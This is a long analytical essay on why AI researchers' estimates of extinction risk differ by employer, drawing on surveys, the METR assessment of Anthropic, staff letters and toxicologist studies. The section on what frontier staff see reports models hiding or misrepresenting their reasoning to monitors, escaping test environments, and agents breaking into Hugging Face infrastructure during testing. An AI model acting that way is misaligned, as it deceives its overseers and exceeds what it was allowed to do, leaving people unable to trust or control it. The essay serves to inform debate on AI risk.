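This suggests that the superforecasters' low extinction estimates in 2022 were based partly on expectations about AI progress that they have since abandoned. However, people who agree that AI will soon be very capable can still disagree about the size of the risk, because they can disagree about whether anyone will be able to control it. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. So even if researchers at one type of employer were better at predicting AI progress, that would be weak evidence that their risk estimates were also more accurate.

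## Access to frontier systems

Two researchers with the same training and forecasting skill may disagree about AI risk because only one has access to unreleased models, internal tests or company practice. A company can give a professor this access in an afternoon, whereas expertise takes years to acquire.

By late 2026, staff at frontier companies knew important things that outsiders did not, and some evidence suggests that such knowledge makes people expect faster AI progress. No large survey has published separate estimates for frontier staff, so it is unknown whether this knowledge also changes their risk estimates. Access can't explain much about ESPAI's industry group, since most of its members work for other kinds of company.

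### What frontier staff can see

Staff at AI companies use new models before the public does, and some models are never released. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" in a risk report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company used it heavily for coding and generating data, found it noticeably better at many internal tasks, and had no plans to release it.

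Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that by November both companies had far more powerful models than those on sale, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Outsiders sometimes see an unreleased model's output without having access to the model. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

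Staff also see safety tests that go wrong. Mills' sources said that the strongest models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists several AI failures that were public by August. OpenAI's agents had broken into the infrastructure of the company Hugging Face during testing, and Anthropic and Meta had reported that their models escaped from test environments. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models. Part of the advantage of access is therefore learning about such events earlier and in more detail than outsiders do.

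Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, but that doesn't show what share of employees agree with these sources. Worried employees may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. Some sources thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, so people who have seen much the same evidence can apparently draw different conclusions.

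### What METR saw at Anthropic

The best-documented case is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers between 12 August and 29 October. METR did not ask to try the models itself.

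Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised them. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other AI developers speed up.

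Someone who looks only at released models can reach a different conclusion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public data fit a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, with no other change in the pace of progress. The data no longer fit that account once internal models are included.

Anthropic's August risk report also had a public and a private version. According to the public version, AI sped up the company's research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa writes that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A reader of the public version could easily have assumed a much smaller speed-up.

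Even people with access did not reach agreement. The METR team was not unanimous, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The speed-up estimated from the benchmark data ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the team assumed task difficulty was distributed, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

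Insiders can also misjudge what they see. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. This is compatible with the twofold estimate, because someone who sets up experiments 12 times faster still has to wait for training runs to finish. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in an earlier risk report, partly because previous research had shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. If people struggle to estimate the effect of a tool they use every day, access alone is unlikely to make them good at estimating the probability of extinction.

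### Why access could raise or lower an estimate

Inside information can raise or lower an estimate of AI risk. Suppose an outsider puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, and a company runs a safety test whose result only its staff will see. The model fails the test in 60% of the futures that end in catastrophe and in 20% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 50 end in catastrophe, and the model fails in 30 of those and in 190 of the other 950. Staff who also started at 5% would therefore raise their estimate to about 14% if the model failed and lower it to about 3% if it passed.

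| | Test failed | Test passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No catastrophe | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Risk estimate of someone who knows the result | 13.6% | 2.6% | |

Staff who see a failure should raise their estimate to 13.6% (30 out of 220), and staff who see a pass should lower it to 2.6% (20 out of 780). The average of these estimates, weighted by how often each result occurs, is exactly 5%. The existence of secret evidence alone therefore gives outsiders no reason to raise their estimate.

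If company staff are visibly alarmed by a test result, outsiders can infer that the test probably went badly and raise their own risk estimates without seeing the result. Mowshowitz makes a similar argument about METR's assessment. People inside the companies had been saying for months that what they knew pointed to rapid progress, so in Mowshowitz's view nobody should have needed the assessment to change their mind.

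Access to frontier systems has limited power to explain why risk estimates differ by employer. A gap between insiders' and outsiders' estimates can last only if outsiders don't know what insiders think, don't believe them, or believe them but weigh the evidence differently. Disbelief may be reasonable, because companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate how powerful their models are.

Access could also affect risk estimates indirectly, by changing beliefs about how fast AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert estimates for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population also cover dates before 2100. In a slow-progress scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in a rapid-progress scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

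| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Two people who both accept the medians for 2100 agree about how dangerous each scenario is, but they can still reach different overall estimates. If, for simplicity, they consider only these two scenarios, an outsider who thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance would put the risk at 4% (a quarter of 10% plus three-quarters of 2%). A company researcher whose access has convinced them that the chance is 75% would put it at 8%, twice as high.

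Access to frontier systems would lower researchers' risk estimates if it showed them that progress was slowing, or that a new safety method worked better than outsiders realised.

### Interviews with frontier and academic researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, compared frontier staff and academics directly. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about AI systems that do AI research. Such systems could help build better successors, which could build better ones in turn. Some researchers call this process an intelligence explosion if it sustains itself without human help.

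Of the 182 people invited, 25 took part. Seven came from a literature search, eight from conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. The sample was therefore not random, and it probably over-represents people interested in the subject.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The main reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would make other risks worse by speeding up AI progress in general. In 17 interviews, people worried that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it.

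The paper does not report how many people in each group held this view, but the totals limit how much the groups could have differed. Five people did not name automation as a top risk. If all five were academics, all seven frontier researchers held the view, compared with four of the nine academics. That is the largest possible gap with frontier staff more worried, but it would still be modest evidence, because five people picked at random from the 16 would all be academics about 3% of the time. Field and colleagues write that the participants with little concern were largely academics, so frontier staff probably were more worried. As in Field's earlier survey, though, the answers are not risk estimates.

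The groups differed more clearly on how hard it would be to automate AI research.

| Group | People | Path to automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies | 7 | Mostly clear |
| Formerly at frontier companies | 4 | Mixed views |
| Academia | 9 | Spread out, with several seeing major obstacles |
| Other industry | 3 | Mostly major obstacles |
| Nonprofits | 2 | Mostly major obstacles |

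Frontier researchers tended to think that steady improvements would be enough, while academics more often thought that AI would first need a conceptual breakthrough. Academics were also more sceptical about explosive growth. However, 16 of the 25 interviewees raised technical doubts about it, and only nine of the 25 were academics, so at least seven of the doubters worked or had worked elsewhere. One frontier researcher expected gradual change that people would see coming, while one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

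The classifications are also somewhat rough. One author developed the categories alone, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted the participants into them for the charts. Nobody measured whether a second person would have sorted the interviews the same way.

*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) groups participants' explanations for the divide into three: believers in the technology move to AI companies, company researchers see progress firsthand, and companies have an incentive to exaggerate. These correspond roughly to job selection, access and employer bias.

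First-hand experience differs somewhat from access. A former frontier researcher described remembering what models could do two and four years earlier, and which arguments from those times later proved false. Much of that history is public, so an academic could look up the same benchmark scores and failed predictions, but might find them less vivid. If frontier staff expect faster progress because they lived through that history, they may be giving public evidence more weight, perhaps rightly, without having any secret evidence.

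Workplace culture differs too. Frontier researchers said their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improving AI. Academics described a profession that rewards scepticism, and one doctoral student said people who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Either culture could change researchers' opinions, or at least what they are willing to say, even if they have never seen an unreleased model.

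Field also describes participants disagreeing on two independent questions: whether AI could keep improving itself beyond human level, and whether the outcome would be good or bad. Seeing an unreleased model mainly helps answer the first.

### Frontier staff in expert panels

Larger panels include some staff from frontier labs, but too few to show what they think as a group. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception or skill at cyberattacks, would have catastrophic consequences within five years if nobody took additional precautions. The 95% interval is about 17% to 26%.

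Only a handful of the participants worked at frontier companies, and the study reports answers only for the panel as a whole. If there were ten, and each gave a probability 50 points higher than the average of the other 262, the panel's average would rise by less than two points, well within the interval. The published figures would therefore look much the same however worried frontier staff were.

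The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is more promising because it surveys the same people repeatedly. It began in June 2025 with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chipmaker Nvidia.

In the first three waves, the four groups made similar forecasts about AI progress. The institute compared every pair of groups on each suitable question and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons (8%). Chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is small, and the comparisons are not independent because the same people appear in many of them.

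This is evidence against a large general difference between industry and the other groups, but it provides little evidence about frontier staff, who were only about a quarter of the industry group. If all 20 of them had given higher forecasts than everyone else in the group, the industry median would still have been only at the 69th percentile of the other 56 people's answers. The forecasts were also about the progress and effects of AI, not the probability of catastrophe.

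LEAP's published summaries of its 2026 forecasts, including those on catastrophe, combine all the experts. Separating the 20 frontier staff from the other 319 experts would help only if the gap between them were very large. If about 47% of experts put the risk at 10% or more, as in ESPAI's general extinction question, chance alone could produce a gap of about 23 percentage points between the two groups.

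### Does publication close the gap?

If access explains a gap between insiders' and outsiders' estimates, the gap should shrink when a company releases a model or publishes its test results. Outsiders' estimates should move towards insiders' estimates, which should stay roughly the same.

In November 2026, METR's assessment led some outside forecasters to expect highly capable AI sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when AI will be so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI systems. Before the assessment, the team member with the earliest forecast gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Five days after the assessment came out, the whole team thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

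The change did not depend on seeing the redacted material. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and read only the public version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concluded from that version that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Before the investigation, the METR team had not expected a substantial speed-up, according to Mowshowitz.

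This evidence supports the idea that some outsiders expected too little progress because they lacked information. It is weaker evidence about risk estimates, since these forecasters revised dates, not probabilities of extinction. They also follow AI companies unusually closely, so a typical professor of machine learning may not have reacted at all. Nobody recorded what frontier staff expected before and after the same publication, so their forecasts may have moved just as far, leaving the gap unchanged.

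The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey accidentally came close to testing whether access to frontier systems affects forecasts. In a wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it asked experts to predict the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic staff who had worked with Mythos could have known before then that most of the predicted progress had already happened. The institute's summary does not show whether panel members from Anthropic gave higher forecasts, or whether anyone answered differently after 8 May.

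No large survey has reported comparing frontier staff's and outsiders' risk estimates before and after a major release. Such releases may also become less useful for testing whether access explains the gap between the two groups. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on governments. If the strongest models stay internal, outsiders will never have the same access as frontier staff, and a gap caused by access could last indefinitely.

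Another approach is to give outsiders access and see what they conclude. METR's reviewers, who don't work for Anthropic, read the private version of the company's August risk report and so saw much of what the company saw. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But they were more inclined to sound a warning, and thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review concerns models that existed in July, and someone can consider those safe while expecting their successors to cause a catastrophe.

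### Differences within a company

Access to frontier systems varies among employees of the same company. An engineer who improves a consumer app may know little about a failed containment test that a safety researcher spent weeks investigating. If risk estimates depend on access, they should differ between teams according to what each team has seen.

Fortune (2026) quotes Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is one person's impression, given while warning the public about AI companies. Greater access could explain the pattern, since senior staff probably see more of the company's internal evidence. But they have also worked there longer, had more time to absorb its culture, and may have joined in its early years because they were already worried about AI.

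A shared culture would make coworkers' estimates similar even when their access differs. Participants in interviews by Field and colleagues generally said that their coworkers held views like their own. This is consistent with a shared culture, but also with selection, because a company may hire people who think alike. A financial stake in the company could also affect the estimates of employees who have never seen a confidential test result.

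People who change jobs could help separate these influences. If access matters most, new employees should revise their estimates soon after they first see the internal models, and people who leave should keep their views until their knowledge goes out of date. Culture would probably change estimates more slowly, both after people join and after they leave. The interviews included four former frontier researchers, whose views on the path to automated research were more mixed than those of current staff. Their information may have been out of date, they may have left because they disagreed with their colleagues, or they may have changed their minds after leaving. Single interviews with four people are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

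## Bias from an employer's interests

Someone who earns a salary from AI development, or a grant from a donor worried about extinction, may give a different risk estimate than they would from the evidence alone. People disagree about whether this bias makes company researchers understate or overstate the risk.

The closest measurements come from surveys of scientists who assess chemicals. Those employed by industry judged chemicals safer than other scientists did, but the surveys couldn't show that the jobs had changed anyone's opinion.

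### How an employer can change an estimate

An employer's interests can bias what a researcher sincerely believes. A researcher whose shares will be valuable only if development continues may look harder for flaws in arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe than in arguments that it won't. They might estimate the risk at 2% when a disinterested person with the same evidence would say 10%, and they would give the same answer in an anonymous survey.

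Researchers may also conform to their colleagues' views. Suppose nine employees would each say 5% and their manager says 25%, for an average of 7%. If everyone moves halfway towards the average, the answers become more alike but the average is still 7%. If the nine instead move halfway towards their manager, they each say 15% and the average rises to 16%. So conformity shifts a group's average only if some people have more influence than others, and it is a form of employer bias only if the influential people's views reflect the employer's interests.

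Finally, people may say something they don't believe, or keep quiet. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* describes a 2024 letter in which current and former staff said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies. Anonymous surveys can reduce this problem, but they can't correct sincerely held biased beliefs.

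An employer's interests may also affect related beliefs without changing the risk estimate. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said the company was racing to build superintelligence first because it believed it was the only responsible AI developer. An employee who shares that belief can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still feel justified in staying, because they think leaving would only help a less careful rival. They don't need to convince themselves that the risk is lower, so a survey that asks only about the size of the risk would not detect this bias.

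### The disputed direction

Each type of employer has interests that could push estimates either way.

| Employer | Could lower estimates | Could raise estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier company | Pay and equity depend on continued development | Alarm makes products look powerful and may bring rules that burden rivals |
| Safety organisation | Donors may avoid causes that look hopeless | Donors fund work on catastrophe |
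| University | Academics gain standing if companies' claims turn out to be hype | Concern about AI can attract research grants |

New York Assemblymember Alex Bores suspects companies of sounding more worried than they act. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he says technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, such as a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. Bores' criticism is about companies' actions, and a researcher can be sincerely worried while the company's lobbyists oppose audits.

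Other critics think alarm is good for business, because saying a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that opponents dismiss companies' calls for coordination as the result of "profits or delusion". Some of Field and colleagues' interviewees made a similar charge. One reply is that alarm can also reduce companies' sales. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the US government had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another. However, officials were reacting to what the models could do, not to employees' warnings.

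A related charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. A $10 million audit is a minor expense for a company with $10 billion in revenue but could ruin a start-up with $20 million. The companies' defence, as experts explained it to Nolan, is that the rules have to bind everyone because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. A company could ask for the same rules either to burden smaller rivals or to slow down without losing ground. OpenAI's opposition to mandatory audits is some evidence against the simplest version of the charge, because a large company could bear audits more easily than its smaller rivals.

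Safety organisations face a similar charge, that they depend on donors who already fear a catastrophe. Critics quoted in Scientific American said something like this about AI Impacts, and Grace replied that funding was easy to find. That reply is less convincing for individual employees, who would probably have to change careers if they concluded that the risk was one in a million. But donors also want their money to achieve something, so an organisation that considers disaster almost certain may struggle to raise funds too. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, describes experts as divided between those who put the danger at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%. A wish to please donors doesn't easily explain the estimates above 90%.

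Academics compete with companies for staff, computing power and public attention, so they may have their own reasons to want company leaders to get less attention. The University College London team complained that researchers' varied opinions are "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", some of whom lead AI companies, as Tech Brew reports. This complaint may serve the team's interests and still be correct. In the team's survey, 54% of researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw them as roughly equal and 9% saw more risks, a wider range of opinion than a few prominent people could represent.

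Employers could plausibly benefit from either higher or lower risk estimates, so knowing where a researcher works is not enough to determine the direction of any bias. ESPAI's equal medians for industry and academia could mean that neither group is biased, that both are biased by similar amounts, or that opposing biases within industry cancel out.

### Surveys of toxicologists

Chemical companies are a simpler case, because they profit when people consider their products safe and have no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

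Lynn (1986), in *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*, interviewed 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists, who protect workers from hazards such as toxic chemicals. They worked for companies, universities and government agencies in three parts of the United States. Lynn asked whether a substance that conclusively causes tumours in laboratory animals should count as a cancer risk for humans, and 27% of industry scientists agreed, compared with 52% at universities and 69% in government. In industry, 80% also agreed that cancer-causing substances have a dose below which they do no harm, compared with a majority at universities and 37% in government.

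Of the industry scientists Lynn interviewed, 89% supported reducing cancer risks even if prices rose, and 67% wanted to keep existing rules on cancer risks at work. But 80% of government scientists wanted to make those rules stricter.

A larger body of work began with *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992). It gave one questionnaire to 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 members of the public in Portland, Oregon, according to an abridged version by Neil (Kraus under a later name), Malmfors and Slovic. One item stated that if a study shows a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. Among the toxicologists, 22% of those in industry agreed, compared with 48.9% of academics and 52.7% of government employees. These figures appear in the Canadian follow-up, *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues),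 which surveyed 150 toxicologists in 1993. A British follow-up, *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996), surveyed 312 in 1994.

Both follow-ups also included a more general statement, that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's.

| Toxicologists | Agree that animal reactions predict human ones | Agree that cancer in animals means cancer in humans | Change |
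|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, industry | 68.2% | 42.1% | −26.1 |
| Canada, government | 68.4% | 56.4% | −12.0 |
| Canada, academia | 71.7% | 58.3% | −13.4 |
| Britain, industry | 51.7% | 29.7% | −22.0 |
| Britain, government | 50.0% | 35.2% | −14.8 |
| Britain, academia | 36.9% | 39.3% | +2.4 |

The gap between industry and academia on the cancer statement was 27 percentage points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. The Canadian groups had between 37 and 60 people each, which gives a standard error of about 10 points. The standard error in Britain was about 7 points. Both follow-up gaps are roughly one and a half standard errors, so neither is conclusive alone. The combined estimate is about 12 points, or about two standard errors, in the same direction as the American result.

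The last column of the table suggests bias more strongly. Industry toxicologists generally trusted animal tests about as much as government toxicologists did, and in Britain more than academics did, but they trusted the tests less when they found cancer. People whose employers sell chemicals have a reason to doubt that result.

Expertise could produce the same pattern. Among all the British toxicologists, 85.5% agreed that animal cancer studies overestimate the risk to humans because some effects occur only at high doses. Industry toxicologists had more experience of testing, so they may have had this limitation in mind. Agreement also fell by 12 to 15 points among government employees, which commercial interest can't explain because they had no products to sell.

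### Could the toxicologists' employers have changed their minds?

Neil and colleagues called the difference an "affiliation bias" and considered it a natural but disturbing result of scientific ambiguity, because other influences have more effect when the evidence doesn't settle a question. In the British report, Slovic and colleagues used the more neutral term "affiliation effect". Both follow-ups warned that toxicologists in different sectors also differed in experience and in the kind of work they did, and that finding the cause would take research designed to find it.

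Gender could explain some of the gap in the British figures, because women were more likely than men to agree with the cancer statement and made up 38.1% of academics but only 22.9% of industry toxicologists. For this 15.2-point difference to explain the whole 9.6-point gap, women's rate of agreement would have to be about 63 points higher than men's. If it were 20 points higher, gender would explain only about three points of the gap. Gender therefore probably explains little of it, but the report does not allow a similar check for type of work.

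None of these studies could rule out job selection, because none recorded what the scientists believed before they took their jobs. For job selection alone to produce the American figures of 22% in industry and 48.9% at universities, the odds of working at a university instead of in industry would have to be about 3.4 times as high for toxicologists who agreed with the cancer statement as for the others. For Lynn's figures of 27% in industry and 69% in government, the odds ratio would have to be about six.

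A sixfold ratio is high, but scientists' politics could have influenced where they worked strongly enough to produce it. Lynn found that 74% of industry scientists had voted for Ronald Reagan, as had 63% of the scientists who believed in thresholds and 30% of those who didn't. A conservative scientist may prefer working for a company to working for a regulator, and may also be more sceptical of regulators' assumptions. Alternatively, years in a company may have made some scientists more conservative. Lynn accounted for age, sex, region, religion and family background, but these don't measure attitudes to regulation before a scientist's first job.

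Lynn concluded that when the science is uncertain, the consequences for regulation influence which assumptions scientists choose, "either consciously or unconsciously". The interviews are consistent with this conclusion but can't prove it. They do show that experts with similar training can differ by 40 points on a technical question depending on where they work. The evidence about AI extinction is more ambiguous than the results of an animal test, so employer bias could be at least as large among AI researchers. But a typical company researcher in ESPAI had much less at stake in the answer than a chemical company's toxicologist did.

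### Warnings from company staff in 2026

Staff at frontier AI companies issued many public warnings about the danger of AI in 2026, which would be surprising if employer bias made everyone there play it down.

Coxon's resignation is the clearest example of someone speaking against their own financial interest. He had done AI research for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, when he accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". According to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026), he left Anthropic after roughly four months, two months before his equity would have vested. He told an interviewer that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation.

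Giving up equity is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said, and it makes the charge of hype implausible in his case, but it isn't evidence that he was right. A public warning can also bring attention and influence, which are possible motives besides money, and Coxon's post passed 150 million views within days.

Others had left AI companies with similar warnings. But this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Axios reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also supported the warning. He saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of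 control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. A senior Pentagon official rejected the warning.

It's less clear that Anthropic's remaining staff were speaking against their interests. In July, their chief executive had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public letter from employees of frontier companies. The signers warned of "a real risk" that AI progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace that progress. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so their employees who gave similar warnings were to some extent agreeing with their employers.

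The letter followed OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach rattled even OpenAI's Sam Altman, a leading proponent of faster AI development, who then said companies might have to pace it. The timing suggests that at least some of the alarm was a response to events rather than marketing, especially since the breach embarrassed OpenAI.

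### How common is concern inside the companies?

A copy of the list of signers by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 entries on 28 July, some of them anonymous, and Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 a few days later. Most employees did not sign, though. Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared signatures on the evening of 28 July with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. The last column below is based on the further assumption that a quarter of the concerned employees at each company signed and nobody else did.

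| Company | Signers | Employees | Share who signed | Share concerned, if a quarter of them signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 39% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 13% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 8% |

Under this assumption, concern is five times as common at Anthropic as at Google DeepMind. But the same signatures are compatible with equal concern everywhere. If 40% of employees at each of the three companies were concerned, about 25% of those concerned signed at Anthropic, 8% at OpenAI and 5% at Google DeepMind. Signing rates could differ this much because of the chief executive's example, or because the organisers knew more people at one company. The count shows that concern exists in several companies, but not how common it is or where it is most common.

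Signing the letter doesn't imply a particular risk estimate either. The letter doesn't mention extinction, and Mowshowitz praises its wording for attracting people who disagree about how large the danger is. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it because preparing for a slowdown seems prudent. Soares criticises the vague wording for playing down the danger. The signers also include recruiters and sales staff, who wouldn't be included in a survey of machine learning researchers.

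Coxon and Hubinger also signed the letter, so the July and September statements come partly from the same people. Counting letters, posts and interviews separately can make a small group of outspoken employees look like many independent sources.

Of the 1,134 entries on the copied list, 267 (24%) were anonymous. Some of these people may value their privacy, but others may have feared consequences at work, even though senior executives had signed. If so, some concerned employees probably didn't sign, and the number of signatures understates concern. But unconcerned employees had no equivalent letter to sign, which may make concern look more widespread than it is.

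### Who is asking

Survey researchers also have employers and funders, and respondents may adjust their answers to suit them. In the Canadian survey of toxicologists, Slovic and colleagues asked how well various groups protected people from health risks. The toxicologists gave the highest rating to Health and Welfare Canada, the government's health department, which had funded the research. The department may have deserved the rating, but respondents who knew of the funding may have rated it more generously.

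A sponsor can also influence a survey through the choice of questions. More than half of Lynn's questions came from other studies of risk, mainly a poll for the insurance broker Marsh and McLennan and another for the oil company Shell. One question was whether events such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had led people to exaggerate the risks of technology. Among industry scientists, 82% agreed, while the other two groups were about evenly divided. A question about whether companies had hidden such risks might have shown a different gap between the groups.

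For AI surveys the worry is usually the reverse, that organisers who fear extinction will attract or encourage high estimates, as Bensinger suspected of the 2021 survey. Grace's test of different logos can't show whether this happens, because it compared only response rates. A sponsor would distort the gap between employers if, say, academics gave a safety group high estimates to be helpful, while company staff gave low ones for fear that the group would use high numbers to campaign against their employer. An experiment that varied the sponsor at random could measure this effect.

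Promising anonymity should help most with people who hide their real opinion, provided they believe the promise. The promise is harder to believe in a survey that compares employers. A machine learning researcher at "a company" is one of thousands, but if the survey also records that someone leads a safety team at one of five frontier companies, colleagues might guess who it is. Frontier staff may therefore be most guarded in the surveys that identify their employers precisely enough to compare them. Lynn faced a related problem because industry scientists had to answer a university researcher in person, including on ethical dilemmas at work. If that made them more cautious, the real gap between industry and university scientists may have been larger than Lynn found.

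## Why a gap alone cannot identify its cause

Selection, expertise, access and employer bias can each produce a gap in risk estimates, and a survey that measures only the gap can't show which of them did. This is a problem of identification, meaning whether the data could single out one explanation even in principle. A larger sample would measure the gap more precisely, but it would not help to identify the cause.

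### One known number and four unknowns

The argument is easiest to state in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A risk of 25% has odds of 1 to 3, and a risk of 5% has odds of 1 to 19. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by the strength of the new evidence, so each piece of evidence adds a number to the log-odds.

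A bias can add a number too. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, models motivated reasoning, in which people lean towards conclusions they find attractive, as

log-odds after news = log-odds before + weight of the evidence + pull of the motive.

In this model, someone with a motive acts as if they had received an extra piece of evidence. A financial interest and a real discovery can therefore move an estimate by the same amount.

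For a group of researchers, write the median risk estimate in log-odds as

*L* = *T* + *S* + *E* + *A* + *B*.

Here *T* is the true value, meaning the log-odds that someone with all the relevant evidence and no bias would give. The other terms are the amounts by which selection (*S*), expertise (*E*), access (*A*) and employer bias (*B*) move the group's median away from *T*. Subtracting group 2 from group 1 gives

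*L*₁ − *L*₂ = (*S*₁ − *S*₂) + (*E*₁ − *E*₂) + (*A*₁ − *A*₂) + (*B*₁ − *B*₂).

The true value cancels because it is the same for both groups. The survey provides the number on the left, but none of the four differences on the right.

Real shifts add up this simply only if each one moves everyone in a group by the same amount. Otherwise, the share of the gap attributed to each cause depends on the order in which an analyst counts the causes, which makes the cause of the gap even harder to identify.

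Suppose, for illustration, that academics and safety researchers answered an identical question, with medians of 5% and 25%. The safety researchers' odds are then 19/3, or about 6.3, times the academics' odds, a gap of 1.85 in log-odds. Each row of the table produces that gap.

| Safety researchers minus academics | Selection | Expertise | Access | Employer bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
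| Worried people took the safety jobs | 1.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.85 |
| Safety researchers know more | 0 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.85 |
| Several causes, one of them opposing | 1.39 | −0.69 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.85 |

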